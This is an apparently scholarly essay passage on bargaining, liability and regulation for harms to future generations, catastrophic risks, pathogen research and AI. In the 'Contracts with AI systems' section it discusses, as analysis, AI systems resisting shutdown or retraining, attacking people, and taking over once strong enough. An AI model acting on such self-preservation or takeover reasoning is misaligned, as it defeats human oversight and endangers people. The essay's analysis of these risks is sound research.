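Housing prices offer some evidence of how much buyers value benefits more than a century away. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) compared permanently owned homes in Britain and Singapore with similar homes on long leases. Buyers paid over 10 percent less for a 100-year lease than for permanent ownership, so they valued the rent after the first century at more than a tenth of the full price. If rents were constant, a gap of exactly 10 percent would imply a discount rate of about 2.3 percent. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel estimated that the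 rate was below 2.6 percent.

In *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues added that the right rate depends on how distant the benefits are and how risky the investment is. Houses are a risky asset, so a project that pays off most when times are bad should have a lower rate than houses do. This is good evidence against applying ordinary stock-market returns to the distant future. But the home buyers were spending their own money on an asset that they or their heirs could sell, so their choices are weak evidence of how much harm they may impose on strangers.

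### Owners as proxies for their successors

The leases also show that a selfish owner can protect people he will never meet. Suppose the valley land earns 100 a year in rent and buyers discount at 2.5 percent, so it sells for 4,000. If buyers know that a leak will halve the rent from year 100, the price falls at once by about 169, and the owner will want at least that much to accept the drums. But if the leak starts in year 200, the price falls by only about 14.

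The owner is an imperfect proxy even when the discount rate is low. He loses nothing if the waste drifts under somebody else's land, and a tenant's illness costs him money only if it lowers the rent. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so its future condition has no price.

Policies that benefit asset owners can also harm other living people. In *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations*, Karp and Rezai (2012) modelled a tax that protects a natural resource. Asset prices rise as soon as the tax begins, because they reflect the later improvement. The old gain because they own the assets, while the young lose through lower real wages unless someone compensates them. In a later model, in *Selfish Incentives for Climate Policy*, Karp, Peri and Rezai (2024) found that changes in asset prices can turn a living generation's gain from climate policy into a loss, or a loss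 into a gain.

The tax system affects how well owners represent the interests of future generations. A government that borrows today and repays the debt later by taxing income can shift the cost to unborn workers. If it has to tax land instead, buyers foresee the tax and pay less for land now, so present owners bear the cost. Rangel (2002), in *How to Protect Future Generations Using Tax Base Restrictions*, found that a land tax prevents this use of debt and leads to more investment in public goods that benefit later generations. But present voters, many of whom own land, would have to adopt the restriction.

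### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a choice like the company's almost certainly affects who will be alive generations later, whereas the discussion so far assumes that the same people will live in the valley in 2226 whatever the company does. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so even a short delay in conception would have produced somebody else. Any large policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the whole population may be different.

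The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls sharply. But if the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been born. As long as the people born after the decline have lives worth living, using up the resources has not made them worse off.

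A rule of compensating victims fails when the harmful act also determines who is born. Suppose Ann is born after the burial with a welfare of 40 units, and that without the burial Bea would have been born instead, with a welfare of 80. Compensation is supposed to leave Ann as well off as she would have been without the burial, but then she would not have existed. The difference of 40 is not Ann's loss, because Bea is a different person. Courts face the same difficulty when a child with a serious inherited condition sues the doctors who failed to warn its parents. If warned, the parents would probably have had a different child. Most courts reject these claims, because negligence law compensates only people whom the negligence made worse off.

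Although the problem does not arise for anyone already alive, it does for many farm animals, which exist only because somebody bred them for food.

David Boonin accepts the reasoning in Parfit's puzzle and concludes that using up the resources is not wrong if the later lives are worth living. He thinks people feel otherwise because a poor quality of life usually means that someone has been made worse off. But according to the encyclopedia, many people who understand that this is not always so still think the policy is wrong.

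Many consequentialists drop the premise that a wrong act must be bad for somebody. On their view, a future containing Bea at 80 is better than one containing Ann at 40, even though they are different people. But if total welfare is what counts, a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Using average welfare instead avoids it, but implies that parents should not have a happy child if everyone else is happier still.

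Other philosophers argue that Ann is still a victim, either because she has a right to be born into good enough circumstances or because a life below some threshold counts as harm. With a threshold of 60, she could claim the shortfall of 20. Parfit doubted that an act violates someone's rights in a way that matters if she is glad to be alive because of it. The threshold would also give Ann no claim if her life were at 65, although Bea would have had 80.

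A different approach compares whoever would fit a description, such as "the residents of the valley in 2226", with and without the burial. The residents will be worse off after the burial than the residents would have been without it, even if they are different people. Parfit replied that no familiar moral principle explains why this makes the act wrong, since no particular person has lost anything.

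These replies support different remedies. Comparing totals can justify a limit on burying waste but does not show whom to compensate. A threshold could support payments to anyone who falls below it. A fund for the valley's future residents fits the comparison of descriptions, and its managers would not need to know who those residents will be.

### Trustees, guardians and ombudsmen

Someone else can represent victims who cannot take part in a deal. How much this helps depends on who instructs the representative and what the law allows them to defend.

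| Substitute | Who instructs it | Who can dismiss it | What it can defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee of a fund | The founder, through the trust deed | A court | The fund's own property |
| Guardian in court | The court, within the law | The court | Rights that already exist in law |
| Ombudsman | The legislature | The government or legislature, which may also abolish the office | Usually only a right to be heard |
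| Owner of a long-lived asset | Himself | Nobody, until he sells | His title and its income |
| AI agent | Whoever writes its instructions | Whoever runs it | Nothing, unless the law grants it a right |

Trustees are in a fairly strong position because they hold real property. The law also provides for unborn beneficiaries. Under an English statute of 1958, for example, a court can approve changes to a trust on their behalf. But a trustee can defend only what somebody has put into the trust.

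A guardian in court needs a right to enforce. *Defining future generations* notes that South Africa's constitution gives future generations rights, and that in 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the protection of fundamental rights against climate change extends into the future. However, the young people who won that case were already alive, and the court held that the unborn do not yet have fundamental rights of their own. Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People’s Future*, describes societies' promises to future generations as unfulfilled. In 2022, New York's highest court refused to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, because habeas corpus protects only humans.

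Ombudsmen have a longer record. In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (2024), the political scientist Michael Rose searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 public bodies that represented future generations in government or parliament, 16 of which still existed. Nearly all could give advice, but only four could force politicians to respond. In Belgium, for example, the government must give reasons when it rejects its sustainability council's recommendations. Only Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and only Hungary's original ombudsman could go to court. Israel's office lasted from 2001 to 2005 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2011, and both ended amid political quarrels and changes of government.

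Two cases are too few to prove that strong offices tend to be abolished early, but the weaker bodies have survived more often. Eight of the ten councils made up of business, union and environmental representatives still exist, compared with four of the nine independent guardians. New guardians replaced two of those abolished.

None of these officials can ask future generations what they want. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022) proposes choosing representatives whom future generations could hypothetically accept. Israel's commissioner avoided guessing at particular wishes and said he tried to keep as many choices open as possible. This aim is sensible for drinking water, but it doesn't help an official choose between options when keeping one open closes another.

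### AI agents for absent parties

In Krier's scheme, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party must make an offer to everyone who would lose access. If he wanted to close it for good, the people who would have swum there in 2100 would get no offer, because every agent serves a living user. Stanford PACS's *Using AI Voice to Make Collective Decision Making* (2024) suggests filling such gaps with generative AI that acts as a proxy for future generations and the natural environment.

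In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested an AI tool that transcribed a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability in real time and simulated what absent stakeholders might have said. Participants and facilitators found that it raised perspectives they had not considered, but they also found some responses too general and worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. The trial supports using such a tool to prompt discussion, but not letting it sign contracts on anyone's behalf.

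A developer can check an agent against the living person it represents, but nobody can do this for an agent that represents the unborn. On *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform where agents deliberate for people, each agent starts from its user's own views. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey question about how important it is that an agent changes its mind only when the person it represents would.

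*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat AI representatives as delegates, judging them by how well they match people's expressed preferences. A trustee instead acts in people's best interests, even when these differ from their stated wishes. The people of 2226 cannot express their wishes now, so an agent for them can only be a trustee, and someone else has to decide what their interests are. The agent will accept $2.7 billion for the trillion-dollar leak if its instructions specify a discount rate of 3 percent, but will demand $137 billion if they specify 1 percent. A company that wrote those instructions would in effect be negotiating with itself.

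An independent public body could write them instead, and give the agent a right to sue or to block a contract. But that body would answer to present voters. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren observed in 1983 that representatives naturally concentrate on people who can vote them in or out. Future people and animals have no vote, and families who don't know about a leak have no reason to vote against it. A parliament can ban the burial without finding anyone to consent or sue, which no private contract can do, but it can also lift the ban once present voters want the money.

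## Actors with whom no reliable deal can be made

The company with the steel drums could not negotiate with its future victims, but it could otherwise have been an ordinary party to a contract, because it wanted money and a court could hold it to its word. A terrorist, by contrast, may want people to die and have no interest in a payment to spare them. An extortionist wants the payment, but paying him encourages others to make threats. A government may sign an agreement that benefits everyone and then break it, because no court can force it to comply.

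### People who want the harm itself

A factory emits smoke to save money, so its neighbours can pay it to stop. Suppose a man plans to release a pathogen because he wants as many people as possible to die. Even if his intended victims offered everything they own, he would not give up the plan, so there is no zone of agreement. There was also none with the parent who refused every offer for her child's life, but her refusal kept the child safe, while his leaves everyone else in danger.

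The danger is greatest when any one of many people can cause a disaster alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods whose supply depends on whoever contributes least. His illustration was Anarchia, a circular island that its citizens have divided into wedges. Each citizen builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. If *x*ᵢ is the height of citizen *i*'s dyke, the island's protection is

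*X* = min *x*ᵢ

The weakest-link rule can help voluntary cooperation. Nobody on Anarchia can leave his own stretch of coast to his neighbours, whereas a victim of the factory's smoke could leave seven others to pay for clean air. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. If one citizen is too poor to build a dyke, the others can pay for it. But this assumes that everyone wants to stay dry. If one citizen wants the island to flood, he can leave a gap in the defences, and *X* is zero whatever the others have agreed.

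Agreements are more effective against accidents than against deliberate harm. If a thousand laboratories each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of releasing a pathogen by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent a year. If 999 of them agree to stop the work, that chance falls to 0.1 percent. But if the remaining laboratory belongs to someone who intends a release, the agreement does almost nothing to prevent it.

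### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Few people have ever had the means to destroy a city, so nobody knows how many would do it if they could. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thought many cities would be destroyed even in the optimistic version.

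Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing crimes and settling conflicts between states. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

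A weapon can be dangerous in this way without being easy to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last long.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk from technologies capable of destroying civilisation by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. If the number required is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, starting from one, then going from 8,000 potential attackers to 4,000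 removes only the cases that require more than 4,000, which make up log 2 / log 8,000 of the risk, or about 8 percent.

Bostrom also finds the usual precautions inadequate as a general solution. Other scientists will rediscover a secret, the police cannot confiscate every piece of glass, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts to prepare an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software monitors for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. The state might have to build it before any specific threat appeared, because the warning could come only days or hours before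 an attack.

One objection to extensive surveillance and world government is that such power is itself a catastrophic risk, and Bostrom concedes much of this. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. He calls even an unused system "turnkey totalitarianism". Technical safeguards might require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, though he doesn't claim to know how likely they are to work. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and he leaves the overall judgment open.

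The comparison depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose the Panopticon cut the yearly risk of devastation from 0.2 to 0.1 percent but created a 0.1 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. If devastation means the death of 15 percent of humanity, the Panopticon would be a bad trade, because the survivors could rebuild, while a tyranny that could detect every plot might never end. If the weapon would kill everyone, the Panopticon looks much better. Intrusive policing may also radicalise people, creating some of the enemies the Panopticon is meant to catch.

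Narrower controls avoid most of this problem. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA to order so that nobody needs a private machine. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers. The case for them is still much stronger because they restrict a few hazardous activities without giving anyone the power to watch the whole population. Krier's exception for catastrophic risk would require limits of this kind, though he doesn't say how much surveillance he would accept to enforce them.

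### Threats made for payment

Extortion means threatening a harm in order to be paid not to do it. Suppose a man has the right to burn tyres in his field. He gains nothing from burning them, but the smoke would cost his neighbours 100. They would pay up to 100 and he would accept anything above zero, so they settle at 50 and the air stays clean. As a single bargain this is a success, but the owner of the next field now has a reason to collect tyres. If each payment attracts an average of *r* new demands, and the neighbours pay those too, the total cost is

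50(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 50/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1/2, they pay 100, which is as much as the smoke would have cost them, and if *r* is 1 or more, the payments never stop.

Changing the entitlement solves this case. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the man has nothing to sell. The entitlement also matters for Krier's trucks. When a truck has to pay the family to use their street, its driver gains nothing by threatening to use it. But if trucks had the right to use the street, an agent that broadcast how much the family would pay to avoid fumes would attract drivers with nothing to deliver. Making bargaining easier would also make this kind of extortion easier.

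A legal right does not help much against someone the police cannot find. Bostrom notes that anonymous hackers have cut off vital city services to extort money, and he expects extortionists to be among those who would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make. If people could commit to never paying, extortionists would have no reason to threaten them. An AI agent with no authority to pay might make that commitment more believable, but city officials would be under enormous pressure to overrule the agent if their whole city were threatened.

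Paying potential attackers may not even make people safer. The neighbours can see whether the tyres are burning, but a man who knows how to make a pathogen keeps that knowledge after he takes the money, and he can return next year for more. Even if the payments attracted no new claimants, buying off half of the 8,000 potential attackers would reduce the danger by only about 8 percent.

### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

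In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that citizens can't reliably pay a ruler to drop a bad policy, because nobody can enforce the deal. Suppose the policy costs the country 100 and earns the ruler 20. According to the political Coase theorem, which extends Coase's reasoning to governments, the citizens could pay him 50 to drop it and everyone would gain. But a ruler who stays in power can take the 50 and bring the policy back, and if he gives up power first, the citizens no longer have to pay him. Acemoglu concluded that many countries keep harmful policies because those policies serve whoever holds power, and not only because people are mistaken about what works.

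A laboratory experiment gives this account some support. *The Political Coase Theorem* found that participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some of them had these options and when using them meant shifting political power. However, participants cooperated more than the theory predicted when they could commit to little, and less when they could commit to a lot, so their behavior depended on more than their ability to commit.

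The same difficulty arises between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, country A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon found two main reasons why they might still fight. Each side may hide its strength and bluff, much as the laundry and the factory did, or one side may be unable to commit to the agreement.

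A change in relative power can create the commitment problem. Suppose A and B dispute a province that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. B would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but A is growing stronger and would have a 90 percent chance of winning one next year. The winner keeps all later revenue, and a war costs each side 10.

- If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, and A expects 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50.
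- A peaceful division of 140 for B and 60 for A would be better for both. Since B can receive at most 100 this year, A must let it have 40 next year.
- Next year, A could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war. It would not settle for 60, so B would get at most 20.
- Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to B, and it attacks now.

Both countries know all these figures and can negotiate freely, but they fight because A cannot commit to being generous once it is strong.

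An advantage in striking first can also eliminate the zone of agreement. If whoever attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning the original territory, each side expects 60 from a surprise attack. A peaceful division would have to give each at least 60, but there is only 100 to divide. Bostrom calls this "safe first strike" and counts it as another way technology could devastate civilisation, even though neither side wants the destruction.

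Powell (2006) argued that disputes over something the parties cannot divide, such as a throne, are also commitment problems. Two claimants could avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning it, but the loser of the draw could still fight.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this theory to states racing to build superintelligent AI. A state about to succeed resembles country A, because it cannot convincingly promise to share the benefits once nobody can force it to. A rival might therefore attack first. This follows from the model, but a real government would also have to believe that the shift in power was close and large, and that an attack could stop it. States often tolerate a rising neighbour because they doubt at least one of these.

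### Automated auditing

Krier offers two countermeasures to Acemoglu's problem. When agents negotiate in public, everyone can see what a thing is worth and who owns it, so a government suffers more political damage if it seizes it. He would also automate the auditing of public spending, the settlement of disputes, and the search for corruption and regulatory capture.

Suppose a ruler would gain 50 by breaking a promise, but would lose 80 if the public found out and removed him. With a 40 percent chance of discovery, he expects to lose 32, so he breaks the promise. If automated auditing makes discovery certain, he expects to lose 80, so he keeps the promise. Most public corruption probably resembles this case, because the official has superiors, voters or courts to fear.

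But if the ruler controls the army and the vote count, so that he loses only 30 from a public scandal, he breaks the promise even though everyone is watching. Auditing shows people what he did but gives them no extra power to punish him. It also doesn't help the two countries that share the province, because neither was hiding anything. The ruler may control the auditing system too, and he could use a complete record of who owns what to decide what to seize.

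Krier's remedy would be stronger if people with different interests each controlled part of the system and the ruler could not replace them. Bostrom proposes roughly this safeguard for surveillance. The safeguard depends on existing limits on the ruler's power, which the software can help maintain but cannot create.

### Contracts with AI systems

The other party to a deal might one day be an AI system that pursues goals of its own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that some future systems will be about as capable as people and have goals that people don't share. People would then want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. The following numbers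 illustrate it, with the human payoff first:

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

They propose that the law give such systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, as it already does for companies. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both. They think a mere right not to be needlessly harmed, such as some animals have, would do little for human safety, partly because people would gain nothing by honouring it, whereas trade gives both sides something to lose.

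Suppose trade raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 6. A side that expects peace no longer gains by attacking, since an attack yields 5. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, which yields 1 rather than 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and each side also needs good reason to trust the other.

Property could also help by giving courts something to take from an AI system that would otherwise be judgment-proof. Trade doesn't require the two sides to share any values, which is a strength of the proposal if nobody knows how to give AI systems the right goals.

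The main objection is that the legal order can't bind a party able to overturn it. If an AI system could take over easily, attacking might be worth 10 to it instead of 5, which is more than the 6 it gets from peace. Contracts give it a reason to keep the peace only as long as it needs the courts or people who can trade. They might also help it stop needing them sooner, if it spends its earnings on computers and influence.

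An expected shift in power creates danger before it happens. If people foresee that AI systems will become too strong to restrain, they are in country B's position and have a reason to strike first. A system that expects its developer to replace it next year has a similar reason to act now. People's promises are not secure either, because a legislature, like the ruler in Acemoglu's problem, can later break them. It could grant AI systems property rights and then repeal them.

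The proposal is therefore most promising for systems that could do serious damage but could not expect to win, and whose wants people can satisfy without giving up much. It is of little use with systems that want to destroy people or take everything they have.

### Bargaining between AI systems

AI systems may also fail to reach agreements with one another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that making each system faithful to its developer would not prevent such failures. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one over Cuba in 1962. Greater intelligence might not be enough either, because two clever negotiators can have different standards of fairness.

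Suppose two systems have to divide 100 units of territory, and one makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It offers 35, which it considers fair because its side would make better use of the land. The other considers only a roughly equal split fair and, to avoid being exploited, has committed to refusing anything below 45. It refuses, and they fight a war that leaves both worse off than a 65–35 or 55–45 split would have. This can happen even if, unlike the laundry and the factory, they know exactly what the territory is worth to each other.

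Two AI systems may also start with different beliefs about how others behave, so that one mistakes the other's sincere threat for a bluff. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that such differences could come from random features of training and could persist because the same past behaviour can support several predictions of what a rival will do next.

If the two systems first tried to agree on a standard of fairness, they would have to bargain over that too, because each possible standard favours one of them. Center on Long-Term Risk admits that sufficiently reasonable systems might settle the matter by discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce them.

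The evidence so far comes from people and is suggestive at best. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, average offers by Western university students were usually 42 to 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Most studies of games between people from different cultures have found less cooperation than within one culture, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that distrust of strangers could explain this. Many AI systems learn from similar data, so their standards may be more alike than those of distant societies.

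The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that AI developers make their systems compatible, or build one system together, before any serious conflict arises. At that stage, developers don't know which standard of fairness would favour them, so they have less to disagree about than their systems might later. But in the Center's simple model, agreement is nearly certain only when one developer is clearly ahead and the others adapt to its choice. In a close race, each developer may insist on its preferred arrangement or commit before learning what the others have chosen.

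## What state enforcement adds, and where it fails

If a court could have divided the 100 units of territory, the two AI systems could have avoided a war without agreeing on what was fair. Within a country, the state can impose such a settlement on people who would never have reached one themselves. It can also act when some of those affected cannot negotiate.

### Four powers that a contract lacks

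A state can deal with holdouts and free riders because it can bind people who refuse to sign a contract. A city can tax all ten victims of the smoke instead of hoping that seven of them volunteer to pay. The same power helps in large groups whose members hide how much they value the outcome.

The state can also forbid conduct before it does any harm. This matters most when the threat of damages is not enough because nothing could repair the harm, the injurer could not pay for it, or the injurer wants it to happen.

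Third, the state can compel disclosure, for example by requiring the company with the leaking drums to run water tests it would otherwise avoid. This can also reveal some of what a factory knows privately when it bargains with its neighbours, but not what the neighbours know privately.

Finally, the state can act for parties who cannot bargain or sue for themselves. American law lets governments sue polluters as trustees for wildlife and other natural resources. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon agreed to pay the federal and state governments $900 million to settle their civil claims.

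### Regulation or liability

A legislature can use these powers through several instruments, which differ in what officials have to know:

| Instrument | When it takes effect | What officials or courts must know | If the injurer is poor or hard to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After the harm | The harm and who caused it | Works badly |
| Tax on expected damage | Before the harm | The expected damage | Works if he can pay the tax |
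| Limit or ban | Before the harm | The damage and the cost of avoiding it | Works if inspectors can detect breaches |
| Compulsory disclosure | Before the harm | What to ask, and whether the answers are true | Informs people but does not stop him |

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four tests for choosing between regulation and liability:

- Who knows more about the danger? If the firm does, liability lets it use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. If a public authority does, regulation has the advantage.
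- Could the injurer pay for all the harm?
- Would he face a suit, or might he escape because nobody can trace the harm to him?
- Which system costs less to run? Courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit firms that never harm anyone.

The comparison of administrative costs is closer than it seems. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

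By these tests, liability suits most ordinary accidents, because the people involved know the risks best, can usually pay and will probably face a claim. Shavell thought that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct limits, and that the law already follows roughly this division.

Regulation and liability can also work together. Suppose half of all plants are ordinary and half are dangerous, and an inspector can't tell them apart. A basic safety system costs 4 and reduces expected harm by 6 at an ordinary plant or 12 at a dangerous one. Adding an advanced system costs another 4 and reduces expected harm by a further 1 at an ordinary plant or 10 at a dangerous one. Owners know which kind of plant they have, but they expect to pay for only half of the harm they do because they may escape a suit or go bankrupt.

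| Rule | Net gain at an ordinary plant | Net gain at a dangerous plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0 (buys nothing) | 14 (buys both) | 7 |
| Basic system required, no liability | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Both systems required, no liability | −1 | 14 | 6.5 |
| Basic system required, with liability | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The requirement covers precautions that owners of ordinary plants wouldn't take under liability alone, while liability gives owners of dangerous plants a reason to act on what only they know. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, reached the same general conclusion, that using both is usually better than using either alone. But if owners expect to pay for only a hundredth of the harm, as they might with a catastrophe, liability doesn't lead any of them to buy either system. The inspector then has to decide without knowing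 what the owners know, and the best he can do is require both systems everywhere, for a gain of 6.5.

### A tax or a limit

Once officials decide to act in advance, they can tax a harmful activity or cap it. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) found no general reason for economists' usual preference for taxes, since an official needs the same information to choose the right tax as to choose the right cap. The two policies have different effects when the official sets them at the wrong level.

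Suppose an official estimates that a factory should cut its emissions by 10 units. At that point, cutting one more unit would cost 10 and prevent 10 of damage, and each further cut costs 1 more than the one before. But cutting is equally likely to cost 2 more or 2 less per unit than he thinks, and he can't change the rule in time. If he sets a limit, the factory cuts 10 units either way. If he sets a tax of 10 per unit, it cuts 12 when cutting costs less than he thought and 8 when it costs more.

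If every unit of smoke does 10 of damage, the right cuts are 12 and 8. The tax produces those cuts and loses nothing, while the limit loses 2 on average. If each further unit of smoke instead does 3 more damage than the one before, the right cuts are 10.5 and 9.5. The limit comes close to these and loses 0.5, while the tax still produces cuts of 12 and 8 and loses 4.5.

In Weitzman's formula, the advantage of the tax over the limit is

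σ²(*C* − *B*) / (2*C*²)

where σ² is the variance of the official's error about the cost of cutting (here 4), *C* is how fast that cost rises, and *B* is how fast the damage rises. This gives +2 in the first case and −4 in the second. A limit is better whenever *B* is larger than *C*. If damage rises very steeply, the loss from a mistaken tax can be enormous, whereas nothing makes a limit go wrong on that scale so easily. Weitzman's illustration was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Naming a price for flights and waiting to see how many arrive would be efficient in a narrow sense, but too few would mean disaster.

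The official's uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula, because it hurts both methods equally unless it is linked to the cost. The case for a tax is stronger when there are many polluters whose costs vary independently, because a single tax leads those who can cut pollution cheaply to cut more.

### Dangerous pathogens

In 2012, several research groups published experiments that produced strains of H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or a terrorist could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

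Two of Shavell's tests clearly favor regulation over liability here. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that many universities self-insure and could not pay for a catastrophe, and that a global pandemic would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers. Victims might also have nobody to sue. In 2007, poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and governments bore the cost. Tracing an attack to a published paper would be even harder.

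Scientists understand their experiments best, which is a reason to rely on liability. But few of them are experts in assessing risk, and intelligence services may know things about terrorists that laboratories don't, so there is also a case for advance review. The great majority of projects endanger nobody outside the building, and for these the cost of inspection favours liability. Advance review therefore makes sense mainly for a small group of experiments.

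Weitzman's criterion gives different answers depending on what officials want to control. If they want to control the number of experiments, and each carries a small, separate risk of a leak, then each additional experiment adds about the same expected damage, which favours a charge. The answer changes if they want to control how easily the virus spreads. Suppose one person in a country of 60 million catches a leaked virus to which nobody is immune. In a simple model, if each case infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 10 cases. If each case infects 1.1 others, there is an 18 percent chance that the virus takes hold and infects more than 10 million people. Damage rises so steeply once each case infects more than one other person that a limit on what experiments may create is much safer than a charge for creating it.

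Farquhar and colleagues propose that laboratories either buy compulsory insurance or pay the state for the expected damage from their work, and that funders count this charge as part of a project's cost. They prefer this to weighing risks against benefits directly because a study for the American government had quantified the risks but not the benefits. Setting the charge requires only an estimate of the risk, and scientists could still decide which work is worth its full price.

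The price would be very uncertain. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic costing $16 trillion implies a charge of $16 million, but if the estimated chance is wrong by a factor of ten, the charge should be $1.6 million or $160 million. Laboratories might also hide accidents that would raise their costs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest ignoring recent accidents when setting the price, which protects honest reporting but discards some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless.

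Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a July 2026 US policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by giving a biological agent certain hazardous properties. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. An independent body reviews doubtful cases, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

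The policy's breadth makes it harder to evade but also harder to follow. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear its vague wording will cause confusion. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, although about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

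A ban can also stop useful work. *Virology under the Microscope* (2023) defends gain-of-function experiments as an ordinary research method and says that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a pandemic more likely. The new policy forbids funding for reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Scientists had already rebuilt that virus, and they later argued that the work had helped manage the 2009 flu pandemic. They have an interest in saying so, but given their claim, officials cannot treat forbidden research as worthless.

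The larger gap is that conditions on federal funding do not bind laboratories that receive none. Congress would have to pass a law to cover privately funded research.

### Advance duties for AI developers

Some AI laws also impose duties before any harm occurs. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, and ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

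California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law gives no official the power to stop a release. Its highest penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

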